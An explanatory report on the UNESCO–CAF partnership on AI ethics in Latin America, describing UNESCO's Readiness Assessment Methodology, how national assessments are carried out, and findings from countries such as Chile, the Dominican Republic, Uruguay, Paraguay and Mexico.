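# The UNESCO and CAF Partnership on National AI Readiness Assessments in Latin America

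## What UNESCO and CAF agreed to do

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, have worked together since 2022 to help governments in the region make policy on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). The work follows UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a non-binding statement of principles and policy measures that its member states adopted in November 2021. UNESCO later wrote the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a questionnaire and procedure that governments can use to assess how prepared they are to put the Recommendation into practice. Several Latin American countries have gone through this assessment. Ministers and senior officials from the region have also met three times to discuss joint work, in Santiago in 2023, Montevideo in 2024 and Santo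 Domingo in 2026.

The partnership began with a letter of intent in May 2022. In announcing the letter, CAF set out a regional council, methods, guidelines and training, but did not specify a sum of money or name any country that would receive help.

### A standard-setter and a lender

UNESCO contributed the standard, its Recommendation, and, a year after the letter, the method for comparing a country with it. In the Recommendation, UNESCO claims the role of principal United Nations agency for promoting the text and undertakes to work with regional organisations to do so. It also had a reason to seek partners beyond the richest countries, because the preamble expresses concern that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate", which risks neglecting local knowledge and the demands of fairness between countries.

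CAF is a bank owned mainly by governments of the region. Its initials come from an older name, Corporación Andina de Fomento (Andean Development Corporation). Over the next five years it plans to put more than $12 billion into projects with a significant digital component, according to News Millenium's *CAF convoca a América Latina y el Caribe a definir su papel* (2026). CAF announced that figure four years after signing the letter, and it is for digital transformation in general, not AI ethics, but it gives an idea of the lending behind the bank's advice.

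CAF had been giving that advice for some time. CAF (2021) reported that it had supported Colombia's AI policy since 2019 with technical assistance, including help with an ethical framework for public-sector AI projects. It was also backing a mission of international experts, led by Sandra Cortesi of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, to plan how the government would carry out the policy. The Inter-American Development Bank and the World Bank supported the mission too. In 2021 CAF also joined fAIrLAC, a regional alliance for the responsible use of technology. Its last large piece of work on the subject before the letter was a regional study with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (OECD and CAF, 2022) appeared in March, two months before CAF and UNESCO announced their partnership.

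CAF justifies its involvement largely by pointing to the region's low investment in AI. Enrique Zapata, a senior executive in its digital transformation department, made this case in a talk summarised in a report on good practice by CLAD, the Latin American centre for public administration. He put AI investment in Latin America and the Caribbean at $8.2 billion in 2023, about 4 percent of the $190 billion invested worldwide. (The summary also gives the region's investment as less than 1.7 percent of that of the United States. Both comparisons cannot be right on the same measure, since the second would put US investment far above the world total.) Zapata said CAF's response is to "lead, finance and support" the adoption of AI in the region, with the aims of transparency, technological sovereignty and governance.

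### What the Recommendation asks of governments

UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, commissioned a global standard in November 2019 and adopted it on 23 November 2021. The text deliberately doesn't give AI a single fixed definition, because any definition would have to change with the technology. It covers systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", from research and design to the end of their use.

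A list of values and principles comes first, including privacy, human oversight and transparency. Eleven policy areas follow, with more practical demands. Governments should require public authorities to assess the ethical impact of AI systems, with outside review and some way for citizens to take part. They should also ensure that harm caused by AI systems is investigated and put right. Public authorities should consider whether AI is appropriate for a task before adopting a system, and governments should prohibit uses that would violate their human rights obligations. A state that buys AI for policing, welfare or the courts should have an oversight body monitor the technology's social and economic effects. Other areas cover retraining for workers whose jobs are at risk, the care of older people, gender equality and the environment.

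The Recommendation says states "should" introduce impact assessments, but it only encourages them to write national AI strategies, set up certification schemes and consider appointing independent AI ethics officers.

Member states are to apply the Recommendation's provisions "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures their constitutional practice allows, and UNESCO cannot compel them to act. Under the final provisions, states remain bound by their existing duties under international law, including human rights treaties. Beyond those duties, the Recommendation's effect depends on whether governments choose to act and have the staff, laws and money to do so.

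In paragraph 49 of the Recommendation, UNESCO recognises that member states "will be at different stages of readiness" to apply it, with scientific, technological, economic, educational, legal, regulatory, infrastructural, societal and cultural differences. A country with no data protection law, for example, cannot sensibly start from the same place as one with a working data protection authority. UNESCO therefore undertook to develop a readiness assessment methodology (RAM) for countries. It also promised support for the Ethical Impact Assessment, a companion tool for examining particular AI systems.

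In paragraph 49, UNESCO offered the method to "interested" member states, so an assessment depends on a government wanting one. It also described readiness as "a dynamic status", which a country can locate at a given moment along several dimensions. This implies that the later country reports are dated profiles, not permanent grades, and that a government could repeat the assessment later to look for change.

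Paragraph 131 of the Recommendation, on monitoring, lists the readiness method as one form of help UNESCO can give. It separately lists a method for evaluating how effective AI ethics policies are, before and after governments adopt them. A country could therefore complete a thorough readiness assessment and still know little about whether its policies work.

### The letter of intent of May 2022

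CAF announced the letter on 26 May 2022, six months after UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, which the announcement misdates to December 2021. CAF's executive president, Sergio Díaz-Granados, signed the letter with Gabriela Ramos, whom CAF (2022) described as UNESCO's Deputy Director-General. Díaz-Granados said that the region needed new tools to improve public management but "must ensure that they meet ethical criteria".

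The main item was a Regional AI Ethics Council of national and local governments, which would help governments apply the Recommendation by developing methodologies, guidelines and training programmes. Including local governments went beyond UNESCO's own structure, since its members are states. CAF also works with local governments, and two years later it was designing ways to finance AI projects for both national and subnational governments.

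CAF was less precise about what the council would do and who would set it up. In its headline, CAF said the council would review "AI ethical criteria", but in the text below it described a body that assists governments and did not mention any power to examine their systems or judge their conduct. It wrote in one sentence that the two organisations "will support the creation" of the council, and in another that they would create it themselves. This difference matters because a council of governments needs governments to join, which neither a bank nor a UN agency can do for them. CAF gave no timetable or list of founding members. Seventeen months later, the governments meeting in Santiago were still only setting up a Working Group "with a view to" an intergovernmental council, according to the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) of the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina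 y el Caribe.

A letter of intent records what two organisations want to do together. It is weaker than a funding contract, which would normally fix an amount, a recipient, a set of products and delivery dates. CAF's announcement contained none of these. CAF was more specific in the agreement it signed in Seville in June 2025 with the Organization of Ibero-American States (OEI), an intergovernmental body for education, science and culture. According to OEI (2025), that agreement concerned AI projects in education management in Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and Paraguay, and included one named product, a regional report. Outsiders can check whether that report appears, but the council is the only item from the 2022 letter concrete enough to check in this way.

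The letter also predates the first national assessments and the publication of the RAM, which limits how much one can read into it. UNESCO published its *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) the following year. CAF did not mention readiness assessments in its announcement. The promise of "methodologies" is broad enough to include them, but it does not commit the bank to paying for them. At least one country's money came from elsewhere. In its *Reporte del Estadio de Preparacion para la Inteligencia Artificial Guatemala* (2026), UNESCO thanks the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for its financial support.

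### What followed the letter

There is no known later agreement between UNESCO and CAF that sets a sum or lists the countries to assess. Their public commitments mostly concern the regional process. After the Santiago summit, two years of UNESCO and CAF support for the Working Group was discussed but still had to be evaluated, according to a summary by CEDIA, an Ecuadorian research and education network. The Ministerial and High-Level Authorities Summit on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2024) approved a Roadmap of joint work, partly "to guide and prioritize the technical support and contribution of UNESCO and CAF". Zapata's talk describes a more formal role that went beyond advising governments. CAF was promoting a Regional AI Alliance, and CAF, UNESCO, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic made up its executive secretariat, which was to prepare the roadmap and organise annual summits.

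Guidelines and training are harder to trace to the letter. In December 2022, seven months after the signing, CAF's library added a booklet on AI ethics, *Recomendaciones éticas para la inteligencia artificial* by Ramos, Rolando and Carrasco Muro (2022). It attributes the region's lag in AI mainly to low investment and weak representation, and urges governments to learn about the new tools and train people to use them ethically. The booklet is at least a joint effort by people from UNESCO and CAF.

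UNESCO has since trained people on a much larger scale. *Dar forma a una IA para las personas*, by UNESCO's directors in Montevideo and Havana (Fernández Polcuch and Lemaistre, 2026), reports that the organization has worked with tens of thousands of judges, prosecutors and judicial institutions in Latin America, and that more than 30,000 people have enrolled in an open online course for teachers. It does not mention CAF, so these numbers are evidence of UNESCO's activity, not the partnership's.

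### CAF's guide for policymakers

CAF has also been working on its own guidance. In August 2024, Colombia's technology ministry held an AI summit in Cartagena, with ministers and other senior officials from 15 countries. Rodrigo Peñailillo, CAF's representative in Colombia, described three parts of the bank's AI work there: collaboration with UNESCO on regional governance, an "enablers guide" to help governments develop policies that promote AI, and financial instruments for AI projects. CAF (2024) gave no title or publication date for the guide, and no published version that clearly matches the description has been found, so its contents are uncertain.

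CAF's earlier policy brief *Uso responsable de la inteligencia artificial en el sector público* (July 2020) gives some idea of how the bank approaches the task. It starts with how governments use AI to deliver services to citizens, make and carry out public policy, and manage their own offices. It then identifies the capacities that make adoption easier, weighs opportunities against risks, and ends with recommendations to Latin American governments on designing and implementing a policy for responsible use.

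The guide and the RAM have different purposes. The RAM first gives a government a diagnosis of how it compares with an ethical standard that UNESCO's members have already agreed. CAF described its guide as help with the next task, writing policy whose stated aim is to promote AI. The two could work together. A ministry might learn from a readiness assessment that it lacks rules on buying AI systems, then use a practical guide to help draft them. But they could also conflict, because under the Recommendation governments should consider whether to use AI for a given task at all, and a guide to enabling AI need not start with that question. CAF also has a commercial interest, since it presented the guide alongside new ways of financing AI projects.

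### The 2026 education observatory

In 2026 the collaboration extended to schools and universities. On 14 April UNESCO launched an Observatory on Artificial Intelligence in Education in Santiago. It is meant to bring the region's 33 education ministries together with researchers and teachers to gather evidence and advise on policy. CAF is one of at least ten partners, alongside Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, the UN's regional economic commission and the Mexican university Tecnológico de Monterrey, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches regional observatory on AI in education* (2026).

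## How a national assessment is carried out

UNESCO launched the RAM in Prague in December 2022, together with the Ethical Impact Assessment. UNESCO (2025) reports that assessments were under way in more than 70 countries by November 2025. They examine a country's laws, ministries, universities, companies and networks. They do not test AI systems, so a government could do well while running software that treats people unfairly.

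In an annex to the method, UNESCO sets out a seven-step work plan for its field offices, which organise the assessments. It describes the plan as an example only, and the offices can adapt it to the country and the budget.

### From the request to the launch event

A government can ask UNESCO for an assessment, or UNESCO's field offices and headquarters can identify a country. UNESCO then seeks the backing of senior politicians, because the researchers will need ministries to talk to them and release data. At the same time, it sets up a National Stakeholder Team, which ideally includes a specialist from the regional UNESCO office, a member of the country's National Commission for UNESCO, and an official from the ministry in charge of AI or digital policy. Other ministries, universities, civil society and business also send people.

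The assessment starts publicly with a launch event, where senior officials declare their support, UNESCO trains the team on the Recommendation and the questionnaire, and the participants agree on a plan with deadlines. Several countries can share one event if money is short.

Political backing helped the assessment in Chile. The Ministry of Science and Technology supplied thorough information because it already wanted to update the national AI policy and was using the RAM to do so. Foresight Consulting (2024), the firm that gathered the information, later published seven lessons from the work. One was that governments resist evaluation, especially when they expect to do badly on some indicators, but cooperate once they see some use in it. However, a ministry with a policy to promote also has a stake in what the assessment finds.

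### Who leads the research

UNESCO's method is inconsistent about who leads the assessment. In the main text, an independent consultant or research organisation conducts it with support from the National Stakeholder Team. In the annex, the team leads, and a local consultant "could be hired" to coordinate its members and combine their contributions. The difference matters when a ministry dislikes a finding, because the ministry has a seat on the team.

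Who carries out the assessment varies across Latin America. Chile used a consultancy. UNESCO's *Colombia* (2025) names three individual consultants, Germán López Ardila, Alejandra Arciniegas Gómez and Humberto Suárez Gómez. In Paraguay, the digital rights group TEDIC provided the lead.

A consultancy is used to running workshops and meeting deadlines, and it can fit its findings to a policy that a ministry is already writing. But it needs future contracts, often from governments, which gives it a reason to be tactful. A university team should be better at judging statistics and research output, but universities are among the institutions being assessed, and few academics are likely to conclude that their country spends too much on research. A civil society group probably knows more about how the law affects people in practice and has less to lose by criticising officials, but it may be assessing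 a field in which it campaigns. For example, TEDIC's researchers concluded that Paraguay needed a data protection law, and when Congress approved one, TEDIC called it "a collective achievement". The conclusion may still have been right, but readers should know about TEDIC's interest.

### The questionnaire

UNESCO staff drafted the questionnaire, and more than 20 outside experts revised it in five groups, one for each dimension of readiness. It opens with general questions about how the government manages AI, then covers each dimension in turn.

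| Dimension | Main subjects | One of the questions, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | AI strategy, data protection, public purchasing, access to information, redress | Can regulators or courts request information about how AI systems work? |
| Social and cultural | Gender and rural gaps, public trust, environment, health, culture | Is there online content for training AI systems in indigenous languages? |
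| Scientific and educational | Research spending, publications, AI courses, graduates | How many university programmes in AI, machine learning or data science are there per capita? |
| Economic | Jobs, companies' spending on AI, business research | Does the country have a strategy for AI's effects on the labour market? |
| Technological and infrastructural | Connectivity, data centres, technical standards, official statistics | How far away is the nearest data centre, in kilometres? |

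Many questions are factual, such as whether the country has a data protection law. The team must give the law's name and a link to its text so that an outsider can check the answer. Further questions cover the law's contents, including whether people can have their data deleted and whether victims of a violation can get compensation.

UNESCO also asks, as a follow-up, whether anyone has assessed the law's efficacy, and repeats this question for nearly every law and policy in the questionnaire. The basic answer covers only whether an evaluation exists, so a "yes" does not mean that the law works.

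Other questions call for judgement. In the general section, UNESCO asks for "the most important challenges to developing AI regulations and policies". A ministry might cite a lack of money, while a rights group might cite the ministry's lack of interest. UNESCO prints this question only once but urges teams to consider it under every dimension, because it uses the answers to write its advice.

Some factual questions are hard to check, such as whether the government tells people when public services use AI to profile them or make decisions about them. An official might say yes because a rule requires it, even if offices ignore the rule.

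The numbers are easier to collect. UNESCO can fill in many of them beforehand from public datasets, including internet use, broadband speed and the share of graduates in science and engineering. A few are rather odd measures of readiness for ethical AI, such as the number per capita of "Kaggle grandmasters", people with the top rank on a website for data science competitions. UNESCO does not expect teams to answer everything, as long as they cover each category. If an international dataset omits a country, the team can use local figures, even if they are not fully comparable.

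Findings from Africa show what the questions can reveal. UNESCO reports that 17 percent of Kenya's rural population had internet connectivity, compared with 44 percent in urban areas, and that most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi. In Senegal, AI farming tools that relied on data from urban, French-speaking regions worked poorly in the countryside and in local languages. Desk research could have produced the Kenyan figures, but the Senegalese problem is easier to discover by talking to people who work with such tools, which is one reason UNESCO makes national consultation part of the method.

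### Consultation, validation and the report

Public-sector participants supply much of the information. According to the website of the Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial, a regional ranking of countries, they use the questionnaire to evaluate the five dimensions, and workshops then add information from business and civil society. About midway through the process, the National Stakeholder Team can hold a workshop to review what is missing. If a ministry has been slow to release data, UNESCO might then go back to the senior officials who promised support.

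Chile's consultation had more than 300 participants. Foresight used backcasting, in which people imagined how AI might have developed in Chile by 2050, for better or worse, and then worked backwards to what the country should do now. The ministry split the discussion into six themes, including work, democracy, regulation and the environment, because the consultants found that broad conversations about AI soon turn into platitudes.

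It also held the roundtables in different regions. People in the north talked about AI in mining, while those in the south were more concerned with its environmental effects. Participants recommended that local governments write their own AI strategies. The consultation also produced a suggestion for a working group on AI in culture and the creative industries. A researcher filling in the questionnaire alone might well have missed both proposals.

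Although the consultation in Chile was large, its 300 participants chose to take part, so their views cannot substitute for a representative survey of Chileans. Foresight Consulting acknowledges that participants in such exercises typically select themselves, and that different groups compete to set the terms of discussion. It describes the 300 as AI experts from civil society, government and academia, while UNESCO, in its notice on the launch of Chile's report, also counts members of the general public among them.

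The team presents a draft report at a concluding workshop and takes comments from a wider group. This is the main form of validation in UNESCO's plan. It can catch factual mistakes and omissions, but no outside body has to check the answers against the evidence, and some of the people commenting may have supplied those answers.

UNESCO introduces the Ethical Impact Assessment at the same workshop so that the team can discuss whether to adopt it. The two tools work at different levels. If a welfare ministry wanted to buy software that flags suspicious claims, a RAM team would look at whether the country has rules for buying AI and a way for people to seek redress. An Ethical Impact Assessment would examine the software and its likely effects on claimants. According to UNESCO, a project supported by the European Commission is piloting both tools in 18 countries.

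The country report describes where the country stands on each dimension and what the government is already doing. It ends with recommendations, which UNESCO calls a roadmap (separate from the regional Roadmap that ministers approve at their summits). In consultation with the government, UNESCO draws up this national roadmap, which is supposed to name the institutions that the country needs to build or strengthen. UNESCO publishes the report on its online observatory and keeps the documents for comparison in case the government asks for another assessment.

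### Paraguay, 2024–2025

In Paraguay, for example, the technology ministry, MITIC, and the national science council, CONACYT, asked UNESCO for technical support in 2024. Maricarmen Sequera of TEDIC led the research and coordination, with Mariela Cuevas, Antonia Bogado and Diana García. Specialists from UNESCO's AI ethics unit gave technical support and comments.

A roundtable of people from government, civil society, business and universities reviewed and validated each stage, whereas UNESCO's plan includes only a single workshop at the end. From August to November 2024, the team held public consultations, working groups and forums with 88 stakeholders. TEDIC also says "more than 50 individuals and organizations" took an active part, but does not explain how the two figures relate.

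The researchers found progress in digital infrastructure, cybersecurity, data governance and the digital economy. They pointed to the government cloud platform Nube Py, a 2022 law that promotes open data in public purchasing, and a national cybersecurity strategy for 2025–2028. The main gaps were in personal data protection, AI training, and statistics on who has access to technology and uses it. Two AI bills were before Congress when the research ended. The researchers welcomed the effort but thought legislators still had to consult more widely and connect the bills to other missing rules, including those on transparency.

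Paraguay's assessment produced ten recommendations. The main ones included a comprehensive data protection law, a national AI strategy written with help from several sectors, and more research and technical training, with updated curricula at all levels of education. Another was to extend digital inclusion to rural and indigenous communities and incorporate the Guaraní language. That recommendation is specific to Paraguay, but the data protection law and AI strategy would suit almost any country that lacked them.

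The research concluded in August 2025, and the public launch was on 28 November. Congress approved a data protection law that same month. The published report is unlikely to have led to the law, because a law needs drafting, debate and votes, and Congress had at most a few days after the launch to act on it. The researchers could have influenced legislators earlier, through the consultations or by sharing drafts. Evidence of that would be something like an amendment that follows their wording or a legislator who cites their work. TEDIC reports the recommendation and the approval together but does not claim that one caused the other.

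The wording also suggests that much of the message came from UNESCO. TEDIC says the research presents a "fundamentally optimistic" view, that ethical governance of AI is compatible with innovation and growth. UNESCO had used almost the same sentence to launch Chile's report, and TEDIC's version keeps the words "we share at UNESCO". The sentence is therefore not a finding about either country, though the researchers in both may well agree with it.

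### Where assessments go wrong

Old statistics are the easiest fault to spot if the report dates each figure. When UNESCO launched Chile's assessment, it gave 2017 figures for household internet access in urban and rural areas and a 2020 figure for public research spending. The ministries' steering committee for the assessment had first met in August 2023. The internet access figures predate the pandemic, when much schooling and office work moved online, but UNESCO also included a 2022 comparison of access to high-speed fixed networks.

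The questionnaire contributes to the problem of outdated data. For differences between boys and girls in science, it cites the 2018 round of PISA, the OECD's international school tests, and several of its other references date from 2021 or 2022. Teams can look for newer data, but some countries have none. Paraguay's researchers sensibly reported the lack of current statistics as one of their findings.

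Delay has a similar effect on the legal findings. In Paraguay, a year passed between the end of the consultations and the report's launch. By then, Congress had approved the law that the researchers had listed as missing, so at the end of 2025 the report was out of date on one of its most important points.

Reliance on a government's description of itself is harder to detect. The government under assessment supplies many of the answers. In Chile, busy officials gave the consultants little information when approached one at a time. In a group, and without any mention of evaluation, each was keen to describe their ministry's work with AI, "even if they are not" using it, as Foresight Consulting puts it in a heading. The method that got officials talking therefore also encouraged them to exaggerate. The same meetings still revealed substantial gaps in knowledge. Ministries that already combined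 databases for welfare programmes were better prepared than others, some of which were only beginning to explore AI.

The risk is probably greater where a government's own AI agency helps to produce the report. UNESCO prepared El Salvador's assessment in cooperation with the National Artificial Intelligence Agency, and Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* describes the country's legal structures as strong. That may be accurate, but a list of laws is not enough to judge it by. A reader would also need evidence of enforcement, such as fines, complaints or court decisions, and comments from people outside government.

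Finally, a government can accept a report and not act on it. UNESCO offers a second assessment, but no country has to take one or publish its progress. Digital Watch noted in 2026 that Paraguay had completed the assessment but still lacked the formal AI strategy that was one of its main recommendations. A year after the launch, Michelena (2026) reported in *Paraguay tiene la energía, pero no la IA* that MITIC, the ministry that would have to do much of the work, had no head. After seven years, the government had also spent only 34 percent of a $130 million loan from the Inter-American Development Bank for its digital agenda. There is no known public account of what has happened to the ten recommendations, though some may be moving forward. UNESCO has said that it is supporting follow-ups to completed assessments and preparing a synthesis of their results.

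### The criticism of readiness indexes

Several organisations rank countries by their readiness for AI. The economist Levy Yeyati (2025) argues in *Are we ready for AI?* that these rankings are poor guides to policy. He compared seven of them and found an average correlation of about 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Estonia ranked fifth in one and 32nd in another.

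Levy Yeyati's more serious objection is that indexes tend to reward things that are easy to count, such as published strategies, patents and new institutions, over the actual use of AI to solve problems. Governments then "invest for the index". He says, citing what he calls anecdotal evidence, that several Latin American countries have published AI strategies, often in English, with almost no money to carry them out. He proposes an alternative index and suggests that CAF and other regional bodies could test it.

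The RAM avoids part of the problem because it produces no overall score or ranking. UNESCO says the aim is "not to rank countries against each other", although it leaves room for comparisons on particular topics. Without a ranking to climb, a government has less reason to publish a strategy for show. A diagnosis is also easier to act on than a ranking. Michelena reports that the 2026 Latin American index placed Paraguay 14th of 20 countries, with 32.6 points out of 100. A minister can see from that result that the country is behind, but the RAM researchers had told the government which law was missing and which language to include.

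In the same month that the RAM was launched in Paraguay, MITIC supported the presentation of a separate assessment by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), known as AILA. According to UNDP's report on Colombia (2024), AILA surveys mostly public-sector respondents about facts and perceptions and, unlike the RAM, scores each dimension and component. AILA therefore depends on what officials say, as the RAM does, and its scores can look more exact than the answers behind them.

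The other part of Levy Yeyati's criticism, about what gets measured, does apply to the RAM. UNESCO has ten follow-up questions about a country's AI strategy, and it collects counts of patents and publications. It also uses scores from existing indexes, so the assessments still include rankings. For example, UNESCO's notice on Chile placed the country 36th of 193 for online government services. But no question requires a government to list the AI systems it uses or to show whether they work.

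Besides checking that documents exist, UNESCO asks whether the strategy has a budget, an implementation plan and a body in charge, which would expose the kind of empty strategy that Levy Yeyati describes. The consultations can also reveal uses of AI that no dataset covers. Levy Yeyati counts the RAM among the attempts to correct for what the indexes miss in developing countries, but warns that local detail reduces comparability. UNESCO is now refining the method. Adding a question about which AI systems each ministry uses, and with what results, would answer much of the remaining criticism.

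## Which countries were assessed and what the reports found

Fourteen Latin American countries were applying the RAM in the second half of 2024, out of about 50 worldwide, according to *RAM Methodology*, an article on the website of ILIA, the regional AI index. The article is undated, but it says Chile's updated AI policy, released in May 2024, came out "last May", and ILIA (2024), that year's edition of the index, includes a case study of the method. The count includes both finished and unfinished assessments, and the article names only four of the countries: Chile, Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba.

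The table lists ten countries, starting with those whose reports are finished. The list is incomplete, so countries missing from it, such as Peru and Ecuador, may still have been assessed. "Not stated" means that the report names no funder, and a dash means that a detail has not been established.

| Country | National body | Consultation | Report | Funder | CAF's documented part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
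| Chile | Ministry of Science | June–July 2023 | 2023 | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | None named in the acknowledgements |
| Dominican Republic | OGTIC, the government technology office | July 2023 | Undated; February 2024 at the earliest | Not stated | Partner; helped design the public consultation |
| Mexico | National AI Alliance (ANIA) | From June 2023 | July 2024 | Not stated | None named in the acknowledgements |
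| Colombia | — | — | 2025 | — | — |
| Paraguay | MITIC and CONACYT | August–November 2024 | November 2025 | — | — |
| El Salvador | National Artificial Intelligence Agency | — | Presented by 2026 | — | — |
| Guatemala | — | — | 2026 | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | — |
| Uruguay | Agesic, the digital government agency | June–August 2023 | None traced; expected as of 2024 | — | Helped open and moderate the strategy dialogues |
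| Cuba | — | — | Expected as of 2024 | — | — |
| Brazil | — | — | — | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation (joint project with UNESCO) | — |

CAF's involvement is clearest in the Dominican Republic and Uruguay. Each government was working on a national AI strategy, and CAF helped it consult the public or specialists about the strategy while UNESCO carried out the assessment.

### Chile

Chile was the first country in the world to complete the assessment, with funding from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation rather than CAF. UNESCO acknowledges this support in its *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) and describes the RAM itself as a result of its partnership with the foundation. When it launched the report, UNESCO announced that the same project also covered Brazil, Senegal and Morocco. The report's foreword mentions CAF only as a supporter of the regional AI council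 that Chile was helping to establish.

Chile already had an AI policy, approved by a decree dated 20 September 2021 (Diario Oficial, 2025), more than a year before UNESCO launched the RAM. The policy came with 70 priority actions and about $32 million over ten years. The government was revising it during the assessment and planned to publish the new version by the end of 2023. The science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, did not present it until May 2024, with more than 100 actions promised for 2026 (Radio Nuevo Mundo, 2024).

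The update therefore came after the assessment, and the people involved say the assessment shaped it. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, said Chile had turned the assessment into concrete action. Etcheverry called the recommendations "invaluable in focusing efforts" during the update. ILIA says the new policy incorporated all of them. That is hard to take literally, because one of UNESCO's main recommendations was to speed up bills on data protection and cybersecurity, which a policy can endorse but only Congress can pass. Others also advised on the policy. MinCiencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) lists a committee of experts that included Álvaro Soto, the director of Chile's national AI centre.

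ILIA also says that the findings were used in a bill to regulate AI systems by level of risk, which reached Congress in May 2024. A group of legislators had introduced an earlier AI bill in April 2023, before the consultations began, and the data protection bill was already in its final stages when UNESCO called for it. The assessment may have improved these bills or sped them up, but Chile's legislators had started work on both subjects without it.

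### The Dominican Republic

CAF played a larger role in the Dominican Republic. In a foreword to the country's report, OGTIC director Bartolomé Pujals describes it as the result of a collaboration between OGTIC, UNESCO and CAF. Guridi adds in *Estado del Ecosistema de IA en República Dominicana* that CAF helped design a public consultation in July 2023 on the national AI strategy, which the government was preparing with support from CAF and UNESCO. The report does not identify who paid for the assessment.

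José Guridi, UNESCO's consultant, founded Foresight, the firm that had worked on Chile's assessment. The title page also names Pujals and eight colleagues. The consultant writing the national strategy supplied the information on the law, and Guridi researched the other dimensions. He filled in the questionnaire, sent OGTIC the answers that needed checking, and included measures the government intended to promote. Finally, he compared the results with a draft of the strategy.

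This saved work and kept the two documents consistent. It also meant that the people preparing the strategy supplied and checked much of the evidence about what it needed to fix.

The government launched the strategy on 11 October 2023. Guridi had finished the main text of the assessment by then, since the first of its 14 recommendations is to complete and launch the strategy. The forewords and closing pages, which mention a training platform that OGTIC opened on 23 February 2024, came later. Anne Lemaistre, UNESCO's regional director in Havana, writes that the overlap allowed the government's team to include UNESCO's recommendations in the strategy. Guridi is more cautious, saying that it was impossible to be sure what an unpublished strategy would cover.

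Guridi reports that the government's draft strategy had no budget and did not cover the infrastructure gap between towns and the countryside, the environmental effects of AI itself, or the use of AI to preserve cultural heritage. A later section of the report presents the strategy as a response to the assessment and a new innovation fund as the answer to the missing budget, but it does not mention the rural gap. The best test of UNESCO's influence would be whether the final strategy covers the subjects missing from the government's draft.

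### Uruguay

Uruguay began its consultation the same summer. Agesic wanted to revise an AI strategy that mainly covered the government's own use of the technology. It opened a series of dialogue tables on 28 June 2023. The opening speakers were Hebert Paguas, Agesic's executive director; María Isabel Mejía, a senior executive in CAF's digital transformation department; and Eleonora Lamm, who ran social and human sciences at UNESCO's regional office. Agesic's *Mesa de diálogo "Inteligencia Artificial"* (2023) records that technical staff from all three organisations moderated the small groups and took notes at that session and at a second one on 6 July.

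The participants came from public agencies, state banks, universities, civil society and companies including Microsoft and Telefónica, and their priorities differed. In one group of 17, a representative of the state insurance company complained that strict rules put it at a disadvantage against international competitors. Marcos Israel Cúneo, of the national human rights institution, asked what the state wanted AI for. He argued that agencies should combine people's data only when they had to, and that humans should supervise any decision that might violate someone's rights. Ana Tuduri, of the civil society group Data Uruguay, wanted measurable goals and somebody responsible for each measure.

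On 22 August Agesic met AI specialists from the public administration and prepared a summary for the participants and the technical teams of Agesic, CAF and UNESCO. Carolina Aguerre, UNESCO's consultant for applying the RAM in Uruguay, took part in another Agesic meeting on the scope of a new strategy running to 2030. The assessment and the strategy therefore involved some of the same people and discussions, as in the Dominican Republic.

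The national strategy for 2024–2030 followed these consultations. According to ILIA, Uruguay's RAM report was expected soon after mid-2024, but no published version is known. Without one, readers can compare the strategy with participants' requests at the dialogue tables, but not with UNESCO's recommendations. CAF's contribution is easier to establish here than the assessment's, because Agesic recorded who attended.

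### Mexico and the later reports

The National AI Alliance (ANIA), not a ministry, requested Mexico's assessment in June 2023. Senator Alejandra Lagunes promoted the alliance, which had presented itself in the Senate two months earlier. The research group Centro-i, led by Elena Estavillo, carried out the assessment, with 18 roundtables and more than 250 participants. In the acknowledgements of *México Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), UNESCO thanks the federal government for taking part in its international forums but names neither a funder nor CAF.

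The main finding was that Mexico had no AI strategy, although it had started work on one in 2018, before most of the region. UNESCO recommended mapping the organisations involved in AI, bringing the relevant law together, deciding who should govern the technology and then issuing a strategy. According to UNESCO (2024), the RAM guided a proposed national AI agenda that the alliance ANIA had presented shortly before the report's launch on 3 July. The government had no duty to adopt the agenda. In 2025, slides from Secihti, the federal science ministry, still cited UNESCO's finding that the country had no strategy.

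The same slides say that Mexico fell 46 places in an index of government readiness for AI. This appears to be a misreading of UNESCO's figures. Mexico was 22nd in 2017, when the index covered 35 countries, and 68th in 2023, when it covered 193. Mexico did lose ground, since all 13 countries that UNESCO lists below it in 2017 had overtaken it by 2023. But most countries in the 2023 ranking were not in the 2017 one, so subtracting one position from the other makes little sense.

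El Salvador and Guatemala finished their assessments later. El Salvador had already passed the data protection and cybersecurity laws that Digital Watch praises, and its assessment recorded them. Guatemala did not yet have a national framework. In Marcasur's *Guatemala outlines AI governance priorities in UNESCO readiness assessment*, the law firm Mayora IP calls the report a step toward one and sees opportunities for AI in public services.

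### How the findings compare

UNESCO's consultants used the same questionnaire in Chile, the Dominican Republic and Mexico within about a year, so some comparison is possible, although the figures do not always cover the same year or use the same measure.

| Finding | Chile | Dominican Republic | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | For the public sector only | None | Autonomous institute (INAI) |
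| Internet access, urban and rural | 89% and 77% of households (2017) | 49% and 31% of households (published 2022) | 84% and 62% of people (2022) |
| Download speed, mid-2023 | 229 Mbps | 21 Mbps | 61 Mbps |
| Gender gap in science and technology degrees | 7% of women graduates, 39% of men | 7% of women graduates, 20% of men | Women are 32% of graduates in these fields |

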